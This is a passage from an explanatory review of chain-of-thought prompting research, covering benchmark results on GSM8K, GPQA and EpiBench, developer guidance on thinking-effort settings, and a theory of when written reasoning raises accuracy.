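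Longer responses aren't necessarily a sign of better reasoning either. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. How far this explains R1-Zero is unclear, because the formula printed in the DeepSeek report has no such division. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, found that responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model got right on its first attempt.

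DeepSeek was more deliberate in shaping the reasoning habits of DeepSeek-R1, the model it built for the public. Before the main reinforcement learning, it trained the model on thousands of long chains of thought, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person. To generate responses to very simple sums, DeepSeek used a prompt with an example answer to "what is 1 plus 2", in which the assistant first thinks that it needs to determine the sum of 1 and 2, then presents a worked solution. A reasoning model that deliberates over 1 + 2 may do so because its developers gave it examples of doing so.

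### Triggering a method or teaching one

A CoT prompt can trigger steps that the model can already write, or it can teach a method that the model wouldn't have used otherwise. "Let's think step by step" can only trigger those steps, while worked examples can also teach a method. A high score with worked examples therefore doesn't show how much of the method came from the model.

CoT-decoding helps separate the two because it supplies no method. Wang and Zhou tested it with PaLM-2 Large on artificial tasks whose difficulty they could adjust. In one, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 70 to 94 percent with two people, from 53 to 57 with three, and from 48 to 55 with four, which is close to guessing. They used 100 problems at each level, so a rise of four points is four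 problems. On a task where the model has to work out who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations, the gain shrank from 11 points with three statements to 4 with five.

They report that the model could find the correct steps when a solution took one or two, but began to struggle at three or more. Their arithmetic results fit this pattern less well. On nested sums, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 8 to 35 percent at one difficulty level and from 0 to 16 percent at the hardest, which are large gains on problems the model could hardly solve before. When it made mistakes on these sums, it typically calculated from left to right and ignored the order of operations.

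On the coin problems, the model often wrote steps but lost track of the coin's state. In one response it noted that Millie and Teressa don't flip the coin and that Conception does, then wrongly concluded that the coin is still heads up. A trigger doesn't help here, because the model is already writing steps. A better way of writing them does help, such as recording the current state after every event. The standard worked examples for the truth-telling task demonstrate this method, and Wang and Zhou found that the model mostly copied the pattern to reach the right answer. They say the examples play a "teaching" role on such tasks.

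*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found similar copying when comparing the words in models' responses with those in their prompts. The models tended to take words about time and action from the worked examples and numbers from the question, so the examples supplied the order of operations and the question the content. On a school arithmetic problem, the model already has a suitable order, which would explain why text-davinci-002 did nearly as well with nonsensical examples as with valid ones. It may not have one for a task invented for a test.

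Worked examples can also show a model what a question means, as they did with the sports sentences given to PaLM in 2022. When PaLM-2 was asked whether it is plausible that "Walker Buehler earned a trip to the penalty box", its answer with CoT-decoding was "Sure, if he's playing hockey." With worked examples, its answer was no, the correct one on the test, because Buehler plays baseball and the penalty box belongs to ice hockey. The first answer is sensible, and it is hard to call it a failure of reasoning. CoT-decoding scored about the same as greedy decoding on this task, 58.0 percent against 58.8, which may be partly because the prompt did not state which rules to apply.

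However, a failed search doesn't prove that the model lacked a method. CoT-decoding varies only the first token and tries only ten options. According to *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), the ten resulting responses often collapse into clusters of very similar wrong ones. Its method chooses a wider spread of first tokens, then branches again at the first point in each response where the model's confidence drops. On a coin problem, that point could in principle be the line where the model missed a flip.

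## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning still help current models?

A chain-of-thought prompt helps less when a model already writes out its steps. It can still help on problems the model would otherwise answer immediately, and it might improve the steps on the others. In the models researchers have tested for this, the remaining gain is mostly small, with one clear exception. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and in newer products a setting outside the prompt does much of what such prompts did.

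### Three small models on school arithmetic

Pushkin and colleagues, who supplied the fruit-drink problem, ran three models on the GSM8K test of about 1,300 problems. Each model got the problem alone, with "Let's think step by step" placed at the start of its response, or after one to sixteen solved examples. Some examples came from GSM8K's training set, and others were correct solutions the model itself had written. For the last column of the table, the model had written those solutions after "Let's think step by step". The last two columns give the best score across the different numbers of examples.

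| Model | Bare problem (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Dataset examples (%) | Model's own examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

"Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points in 2022. It adds only 2.3 points for Mathstral and for Qwen, a net gain of about 30 problems each, but still adds 14.1 for Llama. Llama is the model that answered "16 liters" before doing any working, which it can't do when its response already begins with "Let's think step by step". The phrase therefore keeps Llama from answering immediately, as CoT-decoding did for PaLM-2 by starting from "We". Putting the instruction in the question might well help less, because Llama's response could still begin with an answer, but Pushkin and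 colleagues didn't test that.

They also never told the models to answer immediately. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) did so with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 23.1 percent of 800 GSM8K problems without a chain of thought and 91.1 percent with one. The second score is very close to the 90.9 percent in the table, so the two Qwen models are probably the same or nearly the same. If they are, writing out the steps raises this model's score by up to 68 points, and asking for them raises it by about two. Like Model A in the invented example, it does almost as well with no instruction as when told to reason.

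All three models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024. Their high scores also limit any further gain. Qwen gets only 11 percent of the bare problems wrong, so no prompt could add more than 11 points.

### Why worked examples can get in the way

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with solved examples from GSM8K than with no examples. Given only the problem, it scored 83.8 percent. Mistral, its developer, had reported 77.1 percent with worked examples, which is still well below that score, and Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce Mistral's result.

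They explain the loss as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples show a model how to set out its reasoning, which doesn't help a model that already does so. They also distract the model, because it has to imitate their style and put the answer in the dataset's format, and it may carry over irrelevant details from the example problems.

Mathstral scored 83.3 percent when prompted with eight solutions from its own default responses, but at most 74.2 percent with eight from the dataset. This suggests that the presence of examples barely lowered its score, and that most of the loss came from imitating the style of the dataset's solutions.

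The result was reversed for Llama, whose default solutions worked less well as examples than the dataset's, with a best score of 77.7 percent against 80.3. Some of them reached the right answer without properly justifying it, which the examples were supposed to correct. They still beat giving the problem alone by up to ten points, so a model that often skips its reasoning can learn from almost any example that includes some.

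The case is weaker for Qwen. The paper's text gives 83.4 percent as Qwen's highest score with dataset examples, but its results table lists 87.6, only a point below Qwen's score with the bare problem. Qwen lost more when the prompt also contained instructions about the answer's format. With four examples, adding those instructions lowered its score from 87.6 to 82.8 percent. That fits the idea that formatting interferes with reasoning, but the same instructions did Llama no real harm and slightly helped Mathstral.

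Formatting can also ruin a score without affecting the reasoning. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and one scoring method counted only answers in that format. Given one example, Qwen scored 3.0 percent by this method, because 96.5 percent of its responses had no valid answer in the expected place. When the researchers asked the model to state the final answer from the same solutions, it scored 86.9 percent. With sixteen examples, the format-based score rose to 81.1 percent while the other score slipped to 84.5 percent, so Qwen had learned the answer format rather than better arithmetic.

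Pushkin and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues also concluded, in a separate 2025 paper, that newer models do better on mathematics without worked examples. Neither finding shows that examples are useless on tasks less familiar than school arithmetic.

### Hard questions, asked 25 times each

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested larger commercial models on much harder material. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

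One prompt forbade reasoning: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Another said "Think step by step." A third, the default condition, added no instruction about reasoning and also dropped the usual instruction about how to format the answer. The table compares "Think step by step" with the prompt that forbade reasoning. (The study writes the changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.)

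| Model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | fell |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1 | no significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9 | no significant change |
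| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

For the five models without built-in reasoning, the changes in average accuracy are gains from written reasoning. A user wouldn't get the same gains by adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary question, because most responses in the default condition already contained a short chain of thought before the answer. From the comparison with the default condition, Meincke and colleagues conclude that many models reason without being told to, and they advise letting them do so. The default condition isn't a perfect baseline, because it and the CoT prompt also differ in format instruction. If a model did better with "Think step by step", that difference could be part of the reason.

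The reasoning models in the last three rows presumably wrote a chain of thought under both prompts. If so, the changes of about three points show how much these instructions affect a model that reasons either way. Three points is about six of the 198 questions.

Meincke and colleagues tried several versions of the CoT prompt and found that the exact wording hardly mattered, whereas it had mattered a great deal for text-davinci-002 in 2022. A model that needs the prompt to start reasoning is naturally more sensitive to its wording.

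The two columns of the table often conflict, and an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model answering directly gets four out of ten questions right on all 25 attempts and the other six wrong every time, for an average of 40 percent. When it writes steps, it gets each of the four easy questions right on 24 of 25 attempts and each of the six hard ones right on 10 of 25. Its average rises to 62.4 percent, but it no longer gets any question right on all 25 attempts.

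Small error rates are enough to cause this. If attempts are independent, a model that answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance of getting all 25 attempts right. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance is only 28 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 17.2-point drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it lost any knowledge. A longer response gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and a majority vote over several responses would correct most mistakes of that kind.

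This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well. The model also lost 7.1 points on a looser measure, the share of questions it got right at least 90 percent of the time, so it must have answered some questions wrong three or more times. Its average score, the figure that matters to someone who asks a question once, fell too, so the CoT prompt seems to have made this reasoning model slightly worse.

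The prompt also slowed responses. Models without built-in reasoning took 35 to 600 percent longer (about 5 to 15 seconds) than when they answered directly. Reasoning models took 20 to 80 percent longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds because they were slower to begin with. The delay for models without built-in reasoning is probably smaller when compared with their default responses, which usually include some steps anyway.

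### Settings that replace the prompt

In most current products, the thinking setting is a separate field in the same request as the prompt. Anthropic calls it effort and offers up to five levels, from "low" to "max". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a reasoning effort setting from "none" to "xhigh", and Google's Gemini 3 models have a thinking level from "minimal" to "high".

The defaults differ considerably between models. The table draws on three developer guides: Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, OpenAI's *Model guidance* and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*.

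| Model | If the request doesn't mention thinking | Least thinking available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | on | can't be turned off |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | on | a setting named "between_tools" |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | off |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | low |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | minimal, which may still include a little thinking |

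According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, even when thinking is on, Claude decides for each request whether reasoning would improve the answer, so it may answer a simple factual question immediately but deliberate at length over a hard bug. At the "high" level it almost always thinks, and at "low" it skips thinking on simple tasks. By default, such a model can therefore produce a chain of thought on one test question and none on the next.

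Defaults also change between versions. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the documentation for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, a request with no thinking field ran without thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but runs with it on Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who changed only the model's name in an old script would be comparing direct or visibly reasoned answers with answers that follow hidden reasoning. The limit on response length covers both the thinking and the answer, so a limit that suited the old model may cut the new one off before it finishes.

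The effects of the prompt and the setting also overlap. Anthropic says that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message makes Claude more likely to think, and that "Answer directly without deliberating." makes it less likely. An agent program might add the first phrase on planning steps and the second on routine confirmations. A CoT prompt can therefore raise these models' scores just by making them think more often. Testers can check for this by counting the responses that contain a thinking section.

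An earlier product, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, tied the thinking budget to words in the user's prompt. According to its 2025 documentation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Claude Code*, "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" each triggered a larger budget. These words looked like a CoT prompt but worked as a setting to control how much the model could reason.

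### What developers say about CoT prompts

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its earlier reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, gives the bluntest advice. It tells developers to avoid CoT prompts because the models already reason internally, and "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hurt. It also suggests trying a prompt without examples first, and warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. Mathstral's trouble with the dataset examples is consistent with this warning.

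The guide to GPT-5.5 mostly discusses a different kind of instruction, one that prescribes the steps. OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and letting the model choose the steps unless the exact steps matter. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed that detail, but with GPT-5.5 it can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI also says that higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking and worse output if a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point.

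Google advises developers who used chain-of-thought prompts with Gemini 2.5 to try simpler prompts with Gemini 3 and set its thinking level to "high". It warns that Gemini 3 may over-analyse elaborate prompts written for older models. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* still recommends explicit step-by-step instructions when a first attempt fails. These recommendations are compatible because a reasoning model already reasons without being asked, but a list of steps may give it a method it didn't find by itself.

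Anthropic likewise says that the instruction "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. It is more positive than OpenAI about worked examples, which it says shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking. It keeps CoT prompts as a fallback for when thinking is off, but several recent models, including Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning in the response. The guide to Claude Fable 5 has a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction", so the concern is apparently that people might copy the reasoning, more than accuracy. A CoT prompt that was harmless on an older model can therefore now produce a refusal, which a test that doesn't check for refusals would count as a wrong answer.

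The companies have seen far more use of their models than any outside tester, and their advice is consistent with the measurements on older models. But they don't give scores with it to show how large the effects are. Anthropic tells developers to compare results on a sample of their own requests with and without any such phrase.

### Does the prompt matter again when thinking is off?

People turn thinking off to save time and money. In 2025, when the smallest thinking budget was 1,024 tokens, Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* advised anyone who needed less to turn thinking off and ask for a traditional chain of thought in marked sections. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic now suggests that developers who used to run without thinking try thinking at a low effort level instead. OpenAI similarly reserves the "none" effort level for tasks such as classification and quick lookups, and suggests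 testing "low" first if a task involves planning or several decisions.

With thinking off, a model gains less from a request for step-by-step reasoning if it already reasons in its answer by default. GPT-4o and the other models without built-in reasoning in the Wharton study usually wrote a short chain of thought without being asked, so the request had little to add. Current models with thinking off may behave similarly. The gain should be larger when something else in the prompt discourages written reasoning, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter or keep the answer brief.

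There is also reason to think that newer models might need the prompt more than GPT-4o did. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's default style as more concise and direct than before, Google says that Gemini 3 tends to give direct, efficient answers, and Anthropic calls its latest models, except Opus 5, less verbose. A short visible answer doesn't hurt a reasoning model's performance when the model does its working in the thinking section. If a developer turns that section off and the model keeps its terse style, it may answer without writing out any reasoning first, and a CoT prompt could recover much of the lost performance.

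That is a guess and could be wrong. Qwen3-32B set up Pythagoras's theorem even with its thinking off and an instruction not to reason, so a model can still write steps under both conditions. Scores for GPT-4o or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen can't settle the question for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5. A tester would have to keep thinking off, compare the bare question with a CoT prompt, and read the responses to see whether the bare question produced any steps. This is possible on GPT-5.5, but on Opus 5 the CoT prompt may be declined, and Opus 5.5 has no "off" setting.

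## On which tasks does written reasoning raise or lower accuracy?

Written reasoning helps most on problems that involve calculation or formal logic, where it can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points. On questions about facts, common sense or the meaning of a passage, the average gain is a few points at most, and some models do worse. Most of the evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, who told models in the baseline condition to answer immediately. Their figures therefore measure the effect of written reasoning, not the effect of prompting for it.

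### What 110 papers found

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought (CoT) at least twice. From these they collected experiments that ran a CoT prompt and a direct-answer prompt on the same model and dataset. Where a paper had tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best of each. They left out tool use and methods that combine several responses, which would have given CoT an extra advantage. This left 1,218 comparisons across 264 datasets.

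They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without regard to the scores. Writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. These three categories averaged 45.5 percent without steps and 56.9 percent with them. The other categories averaged 56.1 percent without steps and 56.8 percent with them. The researchers don't count that 0.7-point difference as a success for chain of thought, because writing steps also takes more computation.

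Some tasks outside the three categories also showed large gains, but many of them involve calculation or logic. One, from BIG-Bench Hard, looks like a test of spatial reasoning but mostly requires counting steps. Another asks for two moral judgments, so the model has to combine two simple answers. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known, and a determined reader can find some logic in almost any task. It also doesn't account for a few exceptions, such as a task in which models state how confident they are.

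### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

The researchers also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The models range from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none is a reasoning model. The table gives the average scores. "Soft reasoning" covers questions in everyday language that require more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries and questions from the American law school admission test.

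| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Written reasoning produced its largest gain on any mathematics dataset with Qwen2-7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 20.7 to 87.9 percent. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average across the 14 models. One question in that dataset is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day.

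A task can need several steps and still not benefit from writing them down. MuSiQue contains questions that chain facts together, much like "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" The models averaged about 63.5 percent without written steps and 62.4 percent with them. Sprague and colleagues argue that written steps help when carrying them out takes a lot of computation and tracking, and they support this by testing planning and execution separately. Once a model has the scientist's country, it has little to keep track of, whereas in a long sum each intermediate result depends on the one before.

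The mathematics average also includes some strange scores on GPQA, the science test from which Meincke and colleagues took their questions. Every model scored between 18 and 29 percent on it, with or without steps, about what guessing among four options would give. But Meincke and colleagues found that steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 11.7 points on their subset, so the prompts or the scoring may have been faulty here. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics would be about 37 points instead of 28.

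Other oddities probably inflate the gain. On one set of logic problems, where the answer is true, false or neither, Llama 2 7B got only 8.3 percent right when it answered directly, far below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. It got 47.7 percent right when it wrote out its reasoning. Much of that 39-point improvement may come from fixing whatever made the direct answers so bad. On the same problems, written reasoning lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67.3 percent to 50.3 percent.

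Some of the gains on the other types of task are unlikely to be noise. Sprague and colleagues made 182 comparisons, testing each of the 14 models on each of 13 knowledge, soft-reasoning and common-sense datasets. To limit false positives, they set the significance threshold at 0.05 divided by 182, and 59 comparisons still showed a significant benefit. Ten of the models improved on StrategyQA, which asks questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" As the paper's title says, written steps help "mainly" with mathematics and logic, but they sometimes help with other tasks too.

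### The equals-sign test

Nearly half of those 59 benefits came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Written reasoning raised average accuracy on MMLU from about 71.6 to 74.8 percent, and GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.0 to 72.1 percent.

To find out where these gains came from, Sprague and colleagues separated the questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response from the rest. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU. In an invented example, written reasoning might raise the number of correct answers from 75 to 95 among 150 questions with an equals sign, and from 640 to 641 among 850 questions without one. The questions with an equals sign would then account for 20 of the 21 extra correct answers, or 95 percent.

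The test can detect calculation in subjects that don't sound mathematical. Business was among the categories that gained most from written reasoning, and many of its questions required calculations about money.

The test's weakness is that the equals sign can come from the response. A model that finds a way to calculate the answer will probably write an equation, while one that doesn't may write prose. The questions counted as mathematical may therefore include some on which the model found a useful method, as well as those that are mathematical in themselves. Sprague and colleagues suggest saving money by using chain of thought selectively, but the test is hard to use for this because someone deciding before the model responds has only the question to go on. Among the non-mathematical questions, they found no feature that predicts when chain of thought will help.

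### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the literature analysis with much less human labour. The study used GPT-4o to extract 18,127 results from 1,737 papers posted in 2023 and 2024, then compared CoT results with standard-prompt results from the same table. CoT again helped clearly more on mathematics and symbolic tasks than on other kinds of reasoning.

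This supports the earlier analysis but provides little evidence about newer models. The results cover GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Park and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because few results for them existed at the time. The two analyses also cover mostly the same period, so they may share some papers. GPT-4o also made mistakes when extracting the data. Two doctoral students checked 40 records and found that it had identified the prompting method correctly in 86.3 percent of them.

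Newer evidence also shows that CoT helps with mathematics. In the steering experiments described earlier, Gemma-3-12B scored over 74 points higher on GSM8K with a CoT prompt than when prompted for only the answer, a larger gain than any in Sprague and colleagues' tests.

Checking the other half of the pattern requires a newer test without mathematics, such as *EpiBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,609 questions about epitopes, the patches on foreign molecules where antibodies attach, which models must answer from amino-acid sequences alone. In one task, the models list up to 50 positions where antibodies are likely to bind. In the others, they determine which of four patches a given antibody binds, whether two antibodies bind in the same place, which patch is linked to a useful effect such as neutralising a virus, and whether a mutation disrupts an antibody's binding.

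Nine models answered every question under two prompts. One told them to think step by step, and the other told them to answer directly, without intermediate reasoning. The table shows the average score over the five tasks with the direct prompt, and how it changed with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Direct prompt (average score) | Average change | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
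| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | +5.4 | +3.7 | +7.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 42.2 | +2.7 | −0.6 | +5.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.8 | +1.7 | −1.9 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | +0.5 | −8.1 | +17.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44.0 | 0.0 | −9.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.3 | −1.0 | −10.2 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 42.9 | −2.1 | −7.1 | +5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.3 | −2.2 | −7.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.3 | −2.2 | −11.5 | +5.3 |

Across the nine models, the average change is 0.3 points. With this many questions, the standard error of one model's average change is roughly 1.7 points if the two runs are independent. GPT-5.5's gain is probably real, because it is about three times the standard error and the model improved on all five tasks. The other eight models' average changes are hard to distinguish from zero.

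GPT-5.5's gain is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off with the prompt and don't report the thinking setting. GPT-5.5 thinks by default, so it may have reasoned before its "direct" answers too. In that case, the 5.4-point gain would be the effect of asking a model that already reasons to reason again in its response.

GPT-4o doesn't have that problem, because it has no hidden thinking. With the reasoning prompt, it gained 17.5 points on the task of listing binding positions and lost between 1.4 and 8.1 points on each of the other four. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model organise its search through a long sequence. But the score rewards covering known binding regions, so GPT-4o could also have gained by listing more positions. On a second measure, of how well a model separates binding positions from the rest, it scored 50.5 (chance is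 50) even with the reasoning prompt.

EpiBench fits the pattern, but is weaker evidence for it than a test of nine recent models might suggest. With the direct prompt, scores on the two four-option tasks range from 22.6 to 31.5 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. If the models lack the knowledge to answer, written reasoning would help little, whatever kind of reasoning the question requires.

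### When steps lower accuracy

Some apparent losses in accuracy come from the scoring. In experiments by Sprague and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89.8 percent on a test of everyday physical knowledge when it answered directly and 84.6 percent when it wrote out its reasoning steps. Their software couldn't find an answer in 4.6 percent of the responses with steps, compared with 0.1 percent of the direct ones. If those responses counted as wrong, they explain most of the drop. The same model lost 4.6 points on a test of social common sense, where the software found no answer in 3.5 percent of the responses with steps.

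In reading comprehension, unreadable answers can make written reasoning look more harmful than it is. On passages from the law school admission test, with three solved examples in the prompt, writing out steps lowered the scores of eight out of ten models, and the average score across all ten fell by 3.5 points. But the software could not read an answer in an average of 3.0 percent of responses with steps, compared with none without. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, because its score fell from 70.3 to 60.2 percent even though the software could read every answer.

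In other cases, the model reasons but lacks a good method. In one dataset, the model reads a story about a group of people and must find the best way to assign them to jobs. The next table compares scores on this dataset with no solved examples and with one. In each pair, the first score is for direct answers and the second for answers with steps.

| Model | No example: direct → steps (%) | One example: direct → steps (%) |
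|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.2 → 48.8 | 54.4 → 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8 → 65.2 | 63.6 → 89.2 |
| Phi-3 Small | 61.6 → 47.2 | 46.4 → 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 44.0 | 51.6 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 66.8 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 56.0 |

Writing out steps lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by 6.4 points when the prompt had no example, but raised it by 35.6 points when the prompt included one. Sprague and colleagues explain that the last step, which turns the facts of the story into an answer, is complicated to describe but clear when demonstrated. Someone who tested only without an example might have concluded that reasoning is harmful on this task. For most of these models, reasoning lowered accuracy because the prompt didn't show how to do the last step. Qwen2-72B lost about ten points even with the example, so a demonstration doesn't always fix the problem.

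Written reasoning can also lead a model to rely on a plausible but useless clue. On the EpiBench task about whether two antibodies bind in the same place, the reasoning prompt lowered the scores of six of the nine models. Wang and colleagues examined wrong answers and found that the reasoning often relied on the similarity of the two antibodies' sequences. That clue is of little use on this test because the researchers had matched the pairs so that those that bind in the same place are about as similar as those that don't. They examined only wrong answers with reasoning, so the same clue might have misled the models just as often when they answered directly.

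In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to judge whether a mutation in the coronavirus spike protein would let the virus escape an antibody. The question numbered positions from the start of a fragment and placed the mutation at position 154. The model tried to convert this to the standard numbering. It added correctly but assumed the wrong starting position for the fragment, so it got 472 instead of 484. It then correctly recalled that mutations at 484 can help the virus escape this kind of antibody, decided that a mutation at 472 was not a problem, and gave the wrong answer. With the right position, its knowledge would have led it to the correct answer.

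Whether written steps raise accuracy depends partly on how reliable they are compared with a direct answer. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. The model will then be right about 82 percent of the time. This is a big improvement if its direct answers are right 20 percent of the time, as on many arithmetic problems, but a loss if they are right 90 percent of the time, as on some common-sense questions.

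### Can theory predict the gain?

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) use the structure of a task to try to predict how much chain-of-thought improves accuracy. They treat a problem as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In arithmetic, the state might be the running total, which each operation updates. Steps can go wrong at random, but the correct next state is always the most probable.

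In the theory, the model learns the rules only from *n* examples in the prompt. An example with steps includes every state along the way, while a direct example includes only the first and last. From examples with steps, the model finds by counting which state most often follows each state, then links these predictions. From direct examples, it finds the most common final state for each starting state in the same way.

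The theory also assumes that every state appears often enough to be counted, that one next state is clearly more probable than the others, and that taking the most probable step each time leads to the most probable final answer. Under these conditions, the number of examples the model needs grows roughly as follows.

| Type of example | Examples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Direct | log(k/δ) / (μ × Δ_Q²) |
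| With steps, all following the same rule | log(k/δ) / (T × π × Δ_P²) |
| With steps, following different rules | log(Tk/δ) / (q × Δ²) |

Here k is the number of states, T is the number of steps, and δ is the risk of failure the model can accept. The letters μ, π and q stand for how often the rarest state turns up: at the start, in the long run, and at any step. Each Δ is a margin, the gap in probability between the most probable next state and the runner-up. Δ_Q is the smallest margin for the chain as a whole, and Δ_P and Δ are the smallest margins for single steps. (The full formula for steps with the same rule also has a correction for how quickly the chain forgets its starting state, and a further term that likewise shrinks as T grows.)

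For example, if there are two possible states and each step leads to the right one 80 percent of the time, the margin for one step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After two steps, the final state is right 68 percent of the time, including the times when two mistakes cancel out, so the margin falls to 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The number of examples needed depends on one over the square of the margin, which is about 7.7 for the whole chain and 2.8 for a single step. If both steps follow the same rule, each example demonstrates it twice, which halves 2.8 to 1.4. All else being equal, the model then needs between five and six times as many direct examples as examples with steps.

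If the steps follow different rules, the model has to learn each rule separately, and the advantage can disappear. In a two-step case from Wang, Dong and Lei, the smallest single-step margin is 0.2 and the smallest margin for the whole chain is 0.28, so the model needs about twice as many examples with steps as without.

They tested the theory on language models with purpose-built tasks. In one, a rule adds 1 to a number with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 2. After 8 to 60 examples, the model has to predict the most probable result of two such steps. Examples that showed the steps helped more when both steps used the same rule, and their relative advantage grew when the rules were noisier. Shared rules had the same effect in additions with a fixed modulus and in questions about the "X-th largest city in the Y-th largest state", where steps helped more when both rankings used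 population, or both used area, than when one used population and the other area.

The theory explains these experiments better than it explains the pattern across tasks. It describes how a model learns a rule from examples, but most of the gains that Sprague and colleagues found came from prompts with no examples. It also predicts the most reliable benefit when every step follows the same rule. A GSM8K problem may call for a subtraction, then a multiplication, then a division, yet the benchmark shows some of the largest gains on record.

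The comparison is also uneven, because an example with steps gives the model more information than one that shows only the start and the end. Part of the predicted advantage therefore comes from reading the prompt and would exist even if the model wrote no steps itself. Nye and colleagues faced the same problem with their scratchpads. To show that shared rules and noise explain the wider pattern, researchers would have to measure both on ordinary benchmarks and check whether they predict where written reasoning raises accuracy. Wang, Dong and Lei leave that measurement to future work.

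## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

A model can take a few reasoning steps inside the network before it writes its first token. For example, it can sometimes link two facts or follow two swaps of objects between boxes. For longer chains of dependent steps, it usually has to write down the intermediate results, unless the task is very familiar or splits into parts that the network can compute in parallel.

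### Why writing adds computing power

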